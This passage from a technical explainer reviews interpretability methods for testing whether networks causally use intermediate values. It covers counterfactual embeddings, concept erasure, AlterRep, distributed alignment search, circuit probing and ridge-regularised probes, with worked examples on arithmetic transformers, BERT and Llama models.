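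Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the distance does not guarantee that an edit avoids unnatural routes, and that they have no general way to identify harmful divergence. Averages may also be poor targets. In their three-unit network, the average of the two natural class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network assigns to class B.

One could add a similar term to the loss when making counterfactual embeddings, but giving it too much weight would defeat the purpose of the test. An edit that reached the natural activation for a = 7 and b = 3 would produce 40 whichever algorithm the network used, because it would replace the whole problem rather than just a².

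### Why did similar edits work in BERT and Othello-GPT?

Edits by gradient descent had the predicted effect in BERT's missing-word task and in Othello-GPT, so the method can work. Those experiments differed from the arithmetic ones in several ways, and Lepori and colleagues did not vary them separately, so most explanations for the different results remain conjecture.

The scoring may have hidden partial effects, because the arithmetic tests counted only exact answers. In BERT, Tucker and colleagues looked at a small set of candidate words, 5 for one group of sentences and 18 for the other, and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. They counted even a small consistent shift towards the right words as evidence. An arithmetic edit that raised the probability of 40 from 1% to 20% would count as a failure if another answer had 30%. Lepori and colleagues report no probabilities, so readers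 can't check for such shifts.

Strict scoring cannot be the whole explanation, because the Othello edits also had to produce an exact set of moves. But those edits had less to change, since the network's unedited predictions already averaged fewer than three errors against the new board's legal moves, whereas any change to a² changes the answer to the arithmetic problem. Strict scoring also doesn't explain why the two-task network lost its original answers.

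One possible explanation is that Lepori and colleagues edited only once, while Li and colleagues repeated each Othello edit over several layers. Two studies provide direct evidence against this. Tucker and colleagues edited BERT at a single layer each time, and Brodjian and colleagues later succeeded on standard Othello with a single linear edit. In the one-layer arithmetic network, no attention block follows the edit, so nothing can bring back the old value from another position.

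Tucker and colleagues showed in their follow-up that an edit can miss a second copy of the information that the network uses. If this were the only problem, the network should have kept its original answer. The two-task network kept it only about 2% of the time, so a missed copy alone cannot explain that result.

Poor probe fitting is a plausible cause, because two accurate probes can differ greatly in how well they guide an edit. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tested probes on Llama-2-7B in a case where earlier work had found a usable direction. Ridge probes, which penalize large weights, changed the model's output, but probes without that penalty did not. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that probes based on the difference between class averages were about as accurate as logistic regression but identified directions with more influence on the output. Lepori and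 colleagues mention no weight penalty, and their linear probes had almost twice as many parameters as training examples. They did not test whether probes fitted differently would have worked.

The edits may have failed because the optimiser's steps were too large, which could have carried activations well past the nearest point at which the probe's output changes. Tucker and colleagues made their first edits with a learning rate of 0.0001, while Lepori and colleagues used 0.1, the same rate as for training their probes. If Lepori and colleagues also used Adam, whose first step changes each entry by about the learning rate, a single step would have moved a 128-entry activation by about 0.1 × √128, or 1.1. We can't tell whether that is far, because they do not report how far apart natural activations lie or give a stopping rule for the edits. Repeating the experiment with smaller steps and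 recording the distance moved would test this explanation.

The kind of value being edited may also matter. Changing a disc from "yours" to "mine" requires a push in one direction, and pushing somewhat too far may make little difference. But a² has 57 possible values mod 113, and the MLP block has to distinguish all of them. A softmax probe learns boundaries between these values, so nothing in its loss makes gradient descent stop near the natural activations for 49. An edit could satisfy the probe's criterion for 49 and still produce an activation from which the MLP block computes something else. This explanation fits the arithmetic results, but it too is untested.

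### What a null result can show

In the arithmetic tests, following these probes' gradients with these settings did not give the network a new value that it could use. a² may still play a part in the computation, and whether a null result is evidence against that depends first on what happens to the original answer.

An unrelated answer shows only that the edit disturbed something the network uses. Comparing the edit with a random one of the same size would help show whether the damage was related to the targeted value.

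An unchanged answer is convincing evidence that the network ignores the edited value only if the researcher can also show that the edit could have changed the answer. A separately trained probe should detect the new value, and the same procedure should produce the answer the new value implies when applied to a value that other evidence shows the network uses. Edits to an ignored value should leave the answer unchanged. On the two-task network, edits to used values did not produce the implied answers, and edits to ignored values made the network stop giving its original answers, so the method could not distinguish used values from ignored ones.

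Even a null result that passed all these checks would apply only to the features the probe reads at the edited layer and position. The network could still use the same value in another form or elsewhere.

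## How do counterfactual embeddings compare with other tests of causal use?

Lepori and colleagues also tested the network that computes a² − b² with concept erasure, distributed alignment search (DAS) and circuit probing. All three indicated that the network uses a² and b² as intermediate values. The methods differ in what they change inside the network and in how much the researcher has to know beforehand.

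### Erasing a value

Concept erasure removes the information a linear probe could use to predict a value, without putting in a new value. In amnesic probing, researchers run the later layers on the edited activations and measure how much accuracy the network loses.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) erases a value in rounds. Each round trains a linear probe and removes the probe's direction from every activation:

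h′ = h − (w · h) w

Here w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the probe's weights (3, 4) scale to w = (0.6, 0.8). For the activation (−1, 0), w · h is −0.6, so one round gives (−0.64, 0.48). The probe's score for this point is 0, which is the boundary between its two answers. Other directions may carry the same information, so the next round trains a new probe on the resulting activations.

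A newer method, LEACE, needs only one step. It makes the smallest change that gives every class the same average activation, so no linear probe can predict the class better than one that ignores the activation. Both methods need labels for the value, but not paired inputs or a hypothesis about the rest of the algorithm.

Lepori and colleagues applied LEACE to the activations at P. After the attention block, erasing a² or −b² cut the network's accuracy from 100% to 1.8%. Erasing a + b or a − b cut it to about 35%, even though no probe could decode either value. The larger drop for the squares correctly suggests that the network uses them, but a test for use shouldn't lower accuracy this much when it erases a value that isn't in the activations.

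The damage may come from the number of classes. Lepori and colleagues fitted LEACE to the test problems, which include only about 45 examples of each sum, so the average activations for different sums differ by chance. Making 113 averages equal can remove up to 112 of the activation's 128 dimensions. They did not test this explanation, but they question using LEACE where linear probes perform poorly.

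Erasure wrongly indicated that the network for (a² + b) mod 113 uses b², though the effect was much smaller by the end of training. Mod 113, 3 and 110 have the same square, as do 4 and 109. Erasing b² removes what distinguishes one pair from the other, and the network needs that distinction to add b. Lepori and colleagues conclude that completely erasing either a² or b² would destroy the input.

### Moving an activation across the probe's boundary

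Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, turned INLP into a method for setting a new value. Their method, AlterRep, removes the component along each INLP direction and then puts it back with a chosen sign:

h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |w · h| w

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |w · h| w

The vector h_N is what remains of the activation after INLP, the sum runs over the INLP directions, and α sets the strength of the edit. Every probe then classifies h⁺ as positive and h⁻ as negative. With α = 1, an activation on the wrong side of each probe's boundary moves to its mirror image across that boundary. In the example, (−1, 0) moves to (−0.28, 0.96), the same point that plain gradient descent reached with a target score of +3. With α = 4, it moves to (0.80, 2.40), and the score rises to 12. For a single linear probe, AlterRep and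 plain gradient descent therefore move the activation along the same line, but AlterRep fixes the stopping point in advance.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The verb should agree with "skater" because the blank lies outside the relative clause "the officers love". They trained the probes to distinguish words inside such clauses from words outside them, then edited the activation at the blank toward "inside" or "outside". If BERT uses this information as English grammar requires, the "inside" edit should make "are" more likely and the "outside" edit should do the same for "is".

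The probes' training sentences used only past-tense verbs, so the probes were unlikely to pick up whether a verb was singular or plural. The same word also appeared inside a clause in some sentences and outside one in others, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising words.

Probes could decode the clause boundary at every layer, but the edits changed the verb in the way expected from grammar only in the middle layers. Edits in ten random subspaces did not have this effect. In BERT-base, edits learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, so the probes had captured something more general than the wording of their training sentences.

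AlterRep is designed for features with two values, whereas a² has 57. Lepori and colleagues did not try it on their arithmetic networks.

### Learning which part to swap

DAS uses no probe. It learns which part of an activation to copy from one run into another, in these steps:

1. Choose a complete algorithm and one of its intermediate values, such as a² in a² − b².
2. Take two problems and calculate the answer the algorithm gives when the second problem's value replaces the first's. For a = 5, b = 3 and a = 7, b = 4, the answer is 49 − 9 = 40.
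3. Run the network on both problems, and multiply each activation by the same orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects it without changing its length.
4. Copy the first k entries of the second rotated vector into the first, undo the rotation, and run the remaining layers.
5. Adjust R to make the predicted answer more probable. Repeat with many pairs, then test R on new ones.

The loss is the cross-entropy for the predicted answers:

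L = −Σ log p(predicted answer | activation after the swap)

The rotation matters because a network may spread each value over many entries. Suppose an activation stores two values x and y as (x + y, x − y). A run with x = 1 and y = 2 gives (3, −1), and a run with x = 3 and y = 5 gives (8, −2). Copying the first entry from the second run into the first gives (8, −1), which stands for x = 3.5 and y = 4.5, so the swap changes both values. A suitable rotation R turns the activation into a multiple of (x, y). Copying the first entry there and undoing the rotation gives (5, 1), which stands for x = 3 and y = 2, as intended.

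Lepori and colleagues used boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many entries to swap. After the attention block, swaps produced the predicted answer 98% of the time for a², 99% for −b², and 1% for both a + b and a − b. After the MLP block, they did so 2% of the time for all four. On the network that solves two tasks, swapping the values each task needs succeeded 93% or 94% of the time.

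DAS could not be applied to the remainders that each task ignores, because no algorithm for the task contains them. Swapping an ignored value should not change the answer, but DAS could satisfy that prediction by swapping entries that no later layer uses.

DAS succeeded at the same place in the network where counterfactual embeddings failed. Its advantages there are that it copies entries from a real activation and that its training rewards edits that produce the right output. Because of that training, a success with DAS is less surprising than the one in Othello-GPT, where the edits made no use of the network's moves. A researcher using DAS has to rule out that training produced the required outputs in some other way.

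### Searching the weights

Lepori and colleagues designed circuit probing to identify the weights that compute a value. They freeze the network and train a mask that switches individual neurons in an attention or MLP block on or off. The aim is a small set of neurons whose outputs point in similar directions when the value is the same and in different directions when it is not. For a batch of n examples with outputs v, the loss is

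L = −(1/n) Σᵢ [Σⱼ exp s(vᵢ, vⱼ) / Σₖ exp s(vᵢ, vₖ)] + λ Σ m

The function s is cosine similarity. In the fraction, j runs over the other examples with the same label as i, and k runs over all the other examples. Each mask entry m is 1 if the neuron stays on and 0 if it is off, so the last term penalises large circuits.

Suppose there are four outputs, two for each of two labels. If all four are perpendicular, every similarity is 0 and the fraction is 1/3. If outputs with the same label point the same way and the two labels point in opposite directions, the fraction rises to e / (e + 2/e), or about 0.79. Gradient descent can't adjust a strictly binary mask, so each mask entry starts between 0 and 1, and training gradually forces it to 0 or 1.

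A researcher can then test whether the circuit's outputs on new inputs identify the value, and how the network performs without the circuit. The outputs identified both squares almost perfectly, and removing either circuit reduced the network's accuracy to less than 1%. For a + b and a − b, the search switched off every neuron, so it found no circuit to remove.

The removal result is weaker than it looks, because each of the two circuits contained about 53% of the parameters. Removing a random half of the parameters might have done as much damage, and Lepori and colleagues don't report that control for this network.

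Circuit probing was more informative on the two-task network. The circuits for the two task-specific values differed in only one weight matrix of the attention block, so Lepori and colleagues removed weights only from that matrix.

| Circuit removed | Task 1 accuracy | Task 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| a mod 29 (both tasks), found on Task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| a mod 29 (both tasks), found on Task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
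| b mod 31 (Task 1 only) | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| c mod 23 (Task 2 only) | 48% | 4.8% |

Removing the shared value ruined accuracy on both tasks. Removing a task-specific value harmed its own task much more than the other, but the other task still lost at least half its accuracy, so the separation was only partial. Erasure with LEACE did not separate the tasks, and accuracy was between 2.2% and 4.5% in every case.

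The network for a² + b shows why both checks are necessary. Removing the circuit found for b² destroyed the network's accuracy, which alone would suggest that the network uses b². But b² was little easier to identify from that circuit's outputs than from the identity of b, so Lepori and colleagues do not count the damage as evidence.

Because circuit probing needs only labels, it also works where nobody can write down the full algorithm. Lepori and colleagues looked for a circuit in GPT-2 Small that computes whether the subject is singular or plural, using sentence openings such as "the keys to the cabinet". Removing a circuit from the attention block in layer 6 made the model worse at choosing between "is" and "are", while removing the same number of random neurons did not. They found no such circuit in GPT-2 Medium, but they caution that the method can't show that a computation is absent.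 Circuit probing also can't insert a new value, so it can't test whether the network gives the answer that value implies.

### The four methods on one network

The table gives the results after the attention block for the network that computes a² − b². For counterfactual embeddings and DAS, the figures measure how often the network gave the answer implied by the new value, so a high figure is evidence of use. For the other two methods, they measure the accuracy left after removal, so a low figure is evidence of use.

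| Method | a² | −b² | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual embeddings, linear probe | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| DAS | 98% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Erasure with LEACE | 1.8% | 1.8% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| Removal of the circuit | 0.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 100% |

The next table compares what the methods require, including AlterRep.

| Method | Needs a probe | Needs a full algorithm | Needs paired inputs | Can set a new value |
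|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual embeddings | Yes | Only to predict exact answers | No | Yes |
| AlterRep | Yes, linear | Only to predict exact answers | No | Yes |
| DAS | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Erasure | INLP does, LEACE doesn't | No | No | No |
| Circuit probing | No | No | No | No |

Lepori and colleagues added a test that doesn't read or edit the activations. They continued training the finished network on a² alone, and separately on a + b alone. It learned a² faster than a network trained from scratch, and a + b more slowly, as one would expect if it already computed squares.

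### Checking edits with separate probes

Counterfactual accuracy depends on both whether the edit changed the value and whether the network uses that value. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* measures the first factor alone by applying separately trained validation probes to the edited activations.

Completeness measures how fully an edit changes the targeted value. Let P̂ be the validation probe's probabilities after the edit and P* the probabilities it should give. For an edit that sets a new value, P* gives that value a probability of 1, and

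completeness = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

where δ, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. For erasure, P* is equal for all k possible values, and the formula needs a factor to keep the scale from 0 to 1:

completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) × δ(P̂, P*)

Selectivity measures how little the edit disturbs another property. With P for the probabilities of that property before the edit and P̂ for those after it,

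selectivity = 1 − δ(P̂, P) / m

where m is the largest distance possible from P. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Suppose an edit should change a subject from singular to plural, and the validation probe then assigns "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. If the probabilities for an untargeted property move from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5), the distance is 0.3 and the largest possible distance, m, is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.625. Reliability, the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, is about 0.74. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its low completeness keeps its reliability low.

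The experiments tested BERT on Wikipedia sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where it had to choose between "locks" and "lock". The targeted property was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy". The untargeted property was the number of "keys", the noun just before the blank, which shouldn't affect the verb. The two numbers tend to match in ordinary text, so the study balanced the validation probes' training data to make the two properties independent. It left the correlation in the training data for the probes that guided the edits, because researchers often can't remove such correlations in practice.

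The gradient-based edits followed the gradient of an MLP probe, as counterfactual embeddings do, but could change no entry of the activation by more than a limit ε. The simplest version, FGSM, takes one step:

h′ = h − ε sign(∇L)

where L is the probe's loss for the new value. PGD takes 40 smaller steps and brings the activation back within the limit after each one. AutoAttack combines several such procedures. For erasure, the study tested INLP and RLACE, which chooses a subspace to remove while a linear probe tries to predict the value from what remains. It did not test LEACE.

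Each method has a setting that controls its strength. The table gives the scores in BERT's last layer at the setting with the highest reliability.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

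The gradient edits changed the targeted value fairly well but badly disturbed the other one. But in layers 1 to 9, all three were more reliable than AlterRep, and FGSM and PGD at layer 4 had the best scores of any method. AlterRep led only in layers 10 to 12. The study suggests that BERT may encode number less linearly in its earlier layers. The methods ranked in the same order at each layer when the validation probes were linear, so the gradient edits' lead doesn't depend on using MLP probes for validation.

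INLP and AlterRep use the same linear probes, but INLP, which erases a property, is much less reliable than AlterRep, which changes the property's value. The study's explanation is that an edit from singular to plural has a natural counterpart, the same sentence with "boys", while no English sentence has a subject without number. The validation probe was therefore not trained on anything like an erased activation, and may still favour one answer. Part of INLP's low score may come from the validation probe rather than the edit.

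The study also ran the edited last-layer activations through BERT's output step. BERT originally chose the right verb 98.6% of the time, and most AlterRep settings brought this close to zero. With two verbs to choose from, random damage should leave accuracy near 50%, so a score near zero means the edit reversed the choice. Gradient edits could also do this, but only with limits above the most reliable setting.

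These results come from one model and two properties with two values each, and most of the evidence comes from using probes to evaluate edits made with other probes. The study measured BERT's choice of verb only for edits to the last layer, so validation probes provide the only evidence that gradient edits work better in layers 1 to 9. The limit ε also makes these edits more constrained than the ones that failed on the arithmetic networks.

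### Two tests from 2026

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* replaces the probe with the model's own output scores. For "The key ___ on the table", the method, HDMI, edits the activation to increase the margin

margin = score of "are" − score of "is"

In the last layer, the gradient of this margin is the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors. A step chosen only to raise the score of "are" could raise the score of "is" even more. For example, if the vector for "is" were twice the vector for "are", every step that raised the score of "are" by 1 would raise the score of "is" by 2.

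The paper used validation probes to score HDMI for completeness and selectivity on the same kind of Wikipedia sentences. On Llama 3 8B, HDMI's reliability was 0.87, compared with 0.77 for AlterRep, 0.47 for PGD and 0.42 for FGSM. Without the term for "is", HDMI's score fell to 0.78. On one set of sentences with displaced phrases, however, FGSM scored 0.96 and HDMI 0.63.

HDMI avoids the risk that a probe follows features the model ignores. But its edit is designed to change the output, so a changed output isn't evidence that the model uses the property. The paper instead checks whether the prediction of a probe for the subject's number changes along with the verb. On the arithmetic network, changing the answer from 16 to 40 wouldn't distinguish the two algorithms, because both can produce 40.

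Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, used erasure on small transformers that read sequences of brackets. Each type of bracket must balance by itself, but different types may overlap, so "( [ ) ]" is valid. The network must predict which symbols may come next. A closing bracket is allowed only if a bracket of the same type is still open, so a natural intermediate value is the number of open brackets of each type, called its depth.

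Singh trained a linear probe for each depth and used singular value decomposition to find the direction w along which the probe's weights vary most. The intervention removes some or all of that direction:

h′ = h − α (w · h) w

with α between 0 and 1. With six bracket types, removing the direction entirely took the share of sequences with no errors from 100% to nearly 0%. Removing random directions had no effect.

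The random directions show that not every edit of this kind breaks the network, but they are a weak control. In a 64-dimensional space, removing a random direction reduces an activation's squared length by only 1/64 on average, while the depth direction may account for far more. A fairer comparison would remove an unrelated direction that accounts for as much of the squared length as the depth direction. Singh also passed the edited activations only through the final output layer, so the result shows that this layer uses the depth direction but doesn't show how the transformer keeps count.

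Sharma and colleagues found almost no effect when they removed depth directions from transformers that close nested brackets. A difference between the tasks could explain this, because a network closing nested brackets must track which type of bracket opened most recently, and depth alone doesn't provide that.

### Can an intervention fit any algorithm?

Sutter and colleagues proved that an arbitrarily complex map can match any network to any algorithm, and their proof applies to DAS. The proof's main assumptions are that the network solves the task, that different inputs give different activations at every layer, and that for any given output, each layer has an activation that can produce it.

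The arithmetic network shows how such a match could arise. A flexible map can assign each of the 12,769 activations a code with one part for a + b and another for the rest of the problem. Swapping the first part between two problems creates a code that no natural activation has, so the map can send it to any activation that produces the required answer. The swap then passes the test for a + b even if the network only squares and subtracts.

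Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The hypothesised intermediate value was the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, swaps gave the predicted answer essentially every time, even in models with random weights that couldn't do the task.

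One reply is that the proof shows that a suitable map exists, not that a researcher could learn it from limited data and apply it to new inputs. Sutter and colleagues themselves found that their maps failed on test sentences containing names absent from training, and they conclude that generalisation should be crucial to such analyses.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the problem to an old debate in philosophy. Early accounts held that a physical system carries out a computation if its states map onto the computation's states, and critics replied that almost any system would then qualify. Geiger and colleagues defend using interventions to decide whether a system carries out a computation, but they agree that looser maps may admit too many claims about what a system represents. They propose judging maps by how well they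 support generalisation and prediction.

One example shows that an intervention can succeed because the map itself does the computation. A circuit receives four bits and tests whether the first two are equal (B₁), whether the last two are equal (B₂), and whether B₁ equals B₂. A second circuit computes B₁ and the final answer but never B₂. Comparing B₁ with the answer recovers B₂, so a one-to-one map can translate the second circuit into the first. To change B₁ while holding B₂ fixed, however, the map has to compute the new answer and write it over the one stored in the second circuit.

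Another reply is to allow only linear maps. The arithmetic results partly support this, because boundless DAS, which rotates activations, scored only 1% on a + b and so can't match every hypothesis. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves that even rotations can produce false matches under certain conditions.

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is −1 after "the man" and 1 after "the woman", and does not affect later computation. The second determines the verb, with "are" for positive values and "is" for negative ones, and equals −0.5 for both subjects. Copying only the component along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) from the "woman" activation into the "man" activation changes the latter from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), so the verb becomes "are". The swap makes gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural, although the network never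 uses gender for this.

The paper calls such a combination a parasite feature and reports one when testing a plausible hypothesis about Llama 3.1 8B. The hypothesis is that the model uses an intermediate value for the carried 1 when it adds 27 and 64. If so, replacing that value with "no carry" should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone could not find such a value, but adding a small linear map on two of the rotated dimensions produced swaps that worked well.

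Two checks suggested that the model doesn't use the feature. One direction in the two-dimensional space separated problems with and without a carry, but moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. After the researchers removed both dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before. As they note, models can compensate for missing parts, so the small drop in accuracy is strong evidence but not proof.

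*Parasite Features* also describes an earlier dispute over similar cases. Makelov and colleagues argued that a swap is misleading if it relies on a direction that has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a real feature may lie partly along such a direction. The paper therefore bases its objection on whether the two directions are causally unrelated in the model's normal computation.

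A linear probe could also pick up a parasite feature if its direction changed an unrelated output. With a counterfactual embedding this would happen only by coincidence, because the probe's training never involves the output. DAS trains on the output, so it favors any direction that changes it. In the arithmetic network, erasing either square reduced accuracy to 1.8%, so the high DAS scores for the squares don't fit the pattern that showed the carry feature to be a parasite.

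## Can a linear probe be fitted so that it finds a direction the network uses?

Two probes can read the same value from the same activations with similar accuracy and still point in very different directions. DAS finds a direction by training on the network's outputs instead of fitting a probe to the value, but it needs a full hypothesis about the network's algorithm. Emneby and colleagues tested whether an ordinary regression probe can find nearly the same direction as DAS when it is fitted with a penalty on large weights. Their explanation for why unpenalised probes miss this direction starts with directions along which the activations barely vary.

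### How much weight a direction gets

Any set of activations has principal directions. These are perpendicular directions along which the activations' coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset. A ridge probe with one weight per principal direction minimises

L = Σⱼ (Σᵢ wᵢzᵢⱼ − fⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ²

Here zᵢⱼ is the coordinate of example j along direction i, and fⱼ is the true value for that example, each with its average subtracted. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives an unregularised probe.

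Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the terms that mix two weights cancel, and we can solve for each weight separately. For a single direction, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

w(Σ zⱼ² + λ) = Σ zⱼfⱼ

Dividing both sides by n, the number of examples, gives

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

The covariance, cov, is the average of zⱼfⱼ and measures how much the coordinate and the target rise and fall together. The variance, σ², is the average of zⱼ² and measures how widely the activations spread along the direction.

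Suppose the target has a variance of 1, and the activations have one strong direction and one faint one.

| Direction | σ² | cov | Weight with λ/n = 0 | Weight with λ/n = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.244 |
| Faint | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |

The strong direction explains 25% of the variation in the target, and the faint one explains 1% (cov²/σ²). Yet the unregularised probe gives the faint direction 40 times as much weight, because the activations vary so little along it that the probe has to magnify the differences to use them. Its weight vector is therefore almost 89 degrees from the strong direction. With the penalty, the angle is about 2 degrees, and R² falls only from 0.26 to 0.25.

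The difference matters much more for an intervention. Suppose the later layers use only the strong direction, and two activations differ by 4 along it and by 0.02 along the faint one, two standard deviations in each case. Swapping the component along the unregularised probe's direction changes the strong coordinate by only 0.003, while swapping along the ridge probe's direction changes it by 3.99.

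The faint direction's covariance could easily be due to chance. In a sample of n examples, a direction unrelated to the target still typically has a covariance with it of about σ × σ_f / √n, where σ_f is the target's standard deviation. With 100 examples, that is 0.001 for the faint direction, the same as the value in the table. Chance covariance shrinks in proportion to σ, but an unregularised probe divides it by σ², so the weight grows as the direction gets fainter.

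### Why held-out accuracy can miss the problem

Testing the probe on new examples reveals weights that come from chance covariances in the training data, because those won't recur. A probe can also put weight on a direction that really does covary with the probed value but that later layers don't use. The test won't reveal this, because the direction improves the probe's predictions on new data just as it did in training.

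Noise can also lead a probe to use an entry that carries no information about the value by itself. Suppose one entry of the activation holds the value plus some noise, and another holds only the same noise. A probe with direction (1, −1) subtracts the second entry from the first and recovers the value perfectly, including on new examples.

Probe weights in language models can lie far from the direction in which the classes differ. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared the weights of 150 probes with their activation patterns, which are almost identical to the differences between the class averages. The median cosine similarity was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The weights also changed more than the activation patterns when the probes were trained on a different subset of questions.

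### A network that tracks hidden states

Emneby and colleagues needed a case where they could calculate the correct output after any edit, so they used a four-layer transformer from earlier work, trained to predict symbols from a hidden Markov model. Such a model moves at random between states an observer can't see and emits a visible symbol at each step. This one has three states and three symbols. It stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and each state emits its own most common symbol with probability 0.85.

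The best predictor tracks a belief, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. If the belief assigns all the probability to state 1, the predictor should give that state's symbol a probability of about 77% and each of the others about 11%. If an edit shifts all the belief's probability to state 2, the predictor should give state 2's symbol the 77% instead.

The researchers recorded the network's final activations for every sequence of one to eight symbols and fitted probes for the three belief probabilities. They made the smallest edit to the activations that would give each probe a chosen new reading, using 496 target beliefs and three starting points. They scored the edits by intervention loss, the average squared difference between the network's output after the edit and the output that the target belief implies.

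The unregularised probe predicted the beliefs almost perfectly, but editing along its directions had almost no effect on the output. One principal direction, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. Sampling error can't explain this, because the data covered every sequence, and Emneby and colleagues don't settle where the covariance comes from. Ridge probes had a prediction error about 40 times higher, and the beliefs they reconstructed were visibly distorted. Even so, edits using the best of them mostly produced the right output.

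### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

The second test used 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. The prompt gave a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so the model's next digit indicated the decade. Emneby and colleagues averaged the ten possible digits, weighted by the model's probabilities, to get an expected decade. They fitted probes to predict the true birth year from the layer 8 activation vector, which has 4,096 numbers, at the last token of the name.

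To test a direction, they took two people and copied one activation's component along that direction into the other:

h′ = h + (v · h_source − v · h) v

where v is the direction, scaled to length 1. If the first person was born in the 1920s and the second in the 1980s, the expected decade should move from about 2 to about 8. Earlier work had shown that a usable direction for birth year exists in this model, so a failed swap points to a problem with the probe.

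The table gives the results of both tests. For each test, it shows the ridge probe with the lowest intervention loss. Angles are measured from the direction or plane that DAS found. Prediction error is the mean squared error, and for DAS it comes from a linear readout fitted afterwards.

| Test | Method | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
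| Hidden states | Unregularised probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Hidden states | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Hidden states | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Birth years | Unregularised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Birth years | Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Birth years | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both tests, the unregularised probe is the most accurate predictor but the least effective for interventions. Its loss on birth years is 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe and DAS roughly halve that loss, but control is still partial, since a loss of 6.4 corresponds to a typical error of about 25 years.

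The similarity between the ridge probe's direction and the DAS direction is stronger evidence than the low loss of DAS alone, since DAS was trained to reduce that loss. Each ridge probe was trained only to predict the value, and the intervention results were used only to choose among about a dozen of them. Two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so the 26-degree angle between these two is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

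Emneby and colleagues tested whether the unregularised probe's many faint directions might affect the output in combination, even if each has little effect alone. They let DAS search only among the principal directions to which the probe gave the most weight. In the hidden-state network, seven directions held over 99.9% of the squared weight, and DAS found nothing among them that changed the output. It also found nothing among the top 100 directions in Llama, but these held only 35% of the squared weight, so that check is less complete.

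The researchers fitted and evaluated these probes on the full datasets, without a train/test split. In one separate check, they trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest. On birth years, the unregularised probe's error rose from 0.05 in training to 0.38 on the held-out people, while the ridge probe's barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. Testing on held-out people would therefore have revealed the problem for birth years. On hidden states, however, the unregularised probe still had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's error on held-out sequences, even though edits made through it had no effect.

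### Too much regularisation

As λ increased, the intervention loss fell and then rose again. On birth years, the ridge probe's direction also turned towards the DAS direction and then away from it. The best setting there was λ = 10,000, which adds 1.25 to every variance in the formula. This suppresses directions with a variance of 0.02 but has little effect on those with a variance well above 1.

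The formula suggests one reason why a much larger penalty does harm. When λ/n is far greater than every variance, dividing by σ² + λ/n scales all the weights almost equally, so each weight depends almost entirely on its direction's covariance with birth year. Llama's strongest principal direction has a variance of 25,570. With 8,000 examples and a target variance of 1, its covariance with birth year would typically be about 1.8 by chance alone. A direction with a variance of 4 can't have a covariance above 2, even if it tracks birth year perfectly. An overregularised probe could therefore give a strong but irrelevant direction almost as much weight as a perfect one.

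For the same reason, choosing the probe whose direction has the most variance wouldn't work. That variance keeps growing as λ increases, even after the interventions start getting worse.

### Classification probes

The theory covers regression probes, but most probes in practice classify. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied a similar choice for two-class labels, such as true and false answers or positive and negative reviews. They varied a direction between a regularised classifier and the plain difference between the class averages:

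w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

In the formula (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ, Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ_W describes how the activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. Along each principal direction of Σ_W, the formula divides the difference by the variance plus λ, much as the ridge formula does. When λ is very large, the result points in nearly the same direction as Δμ.

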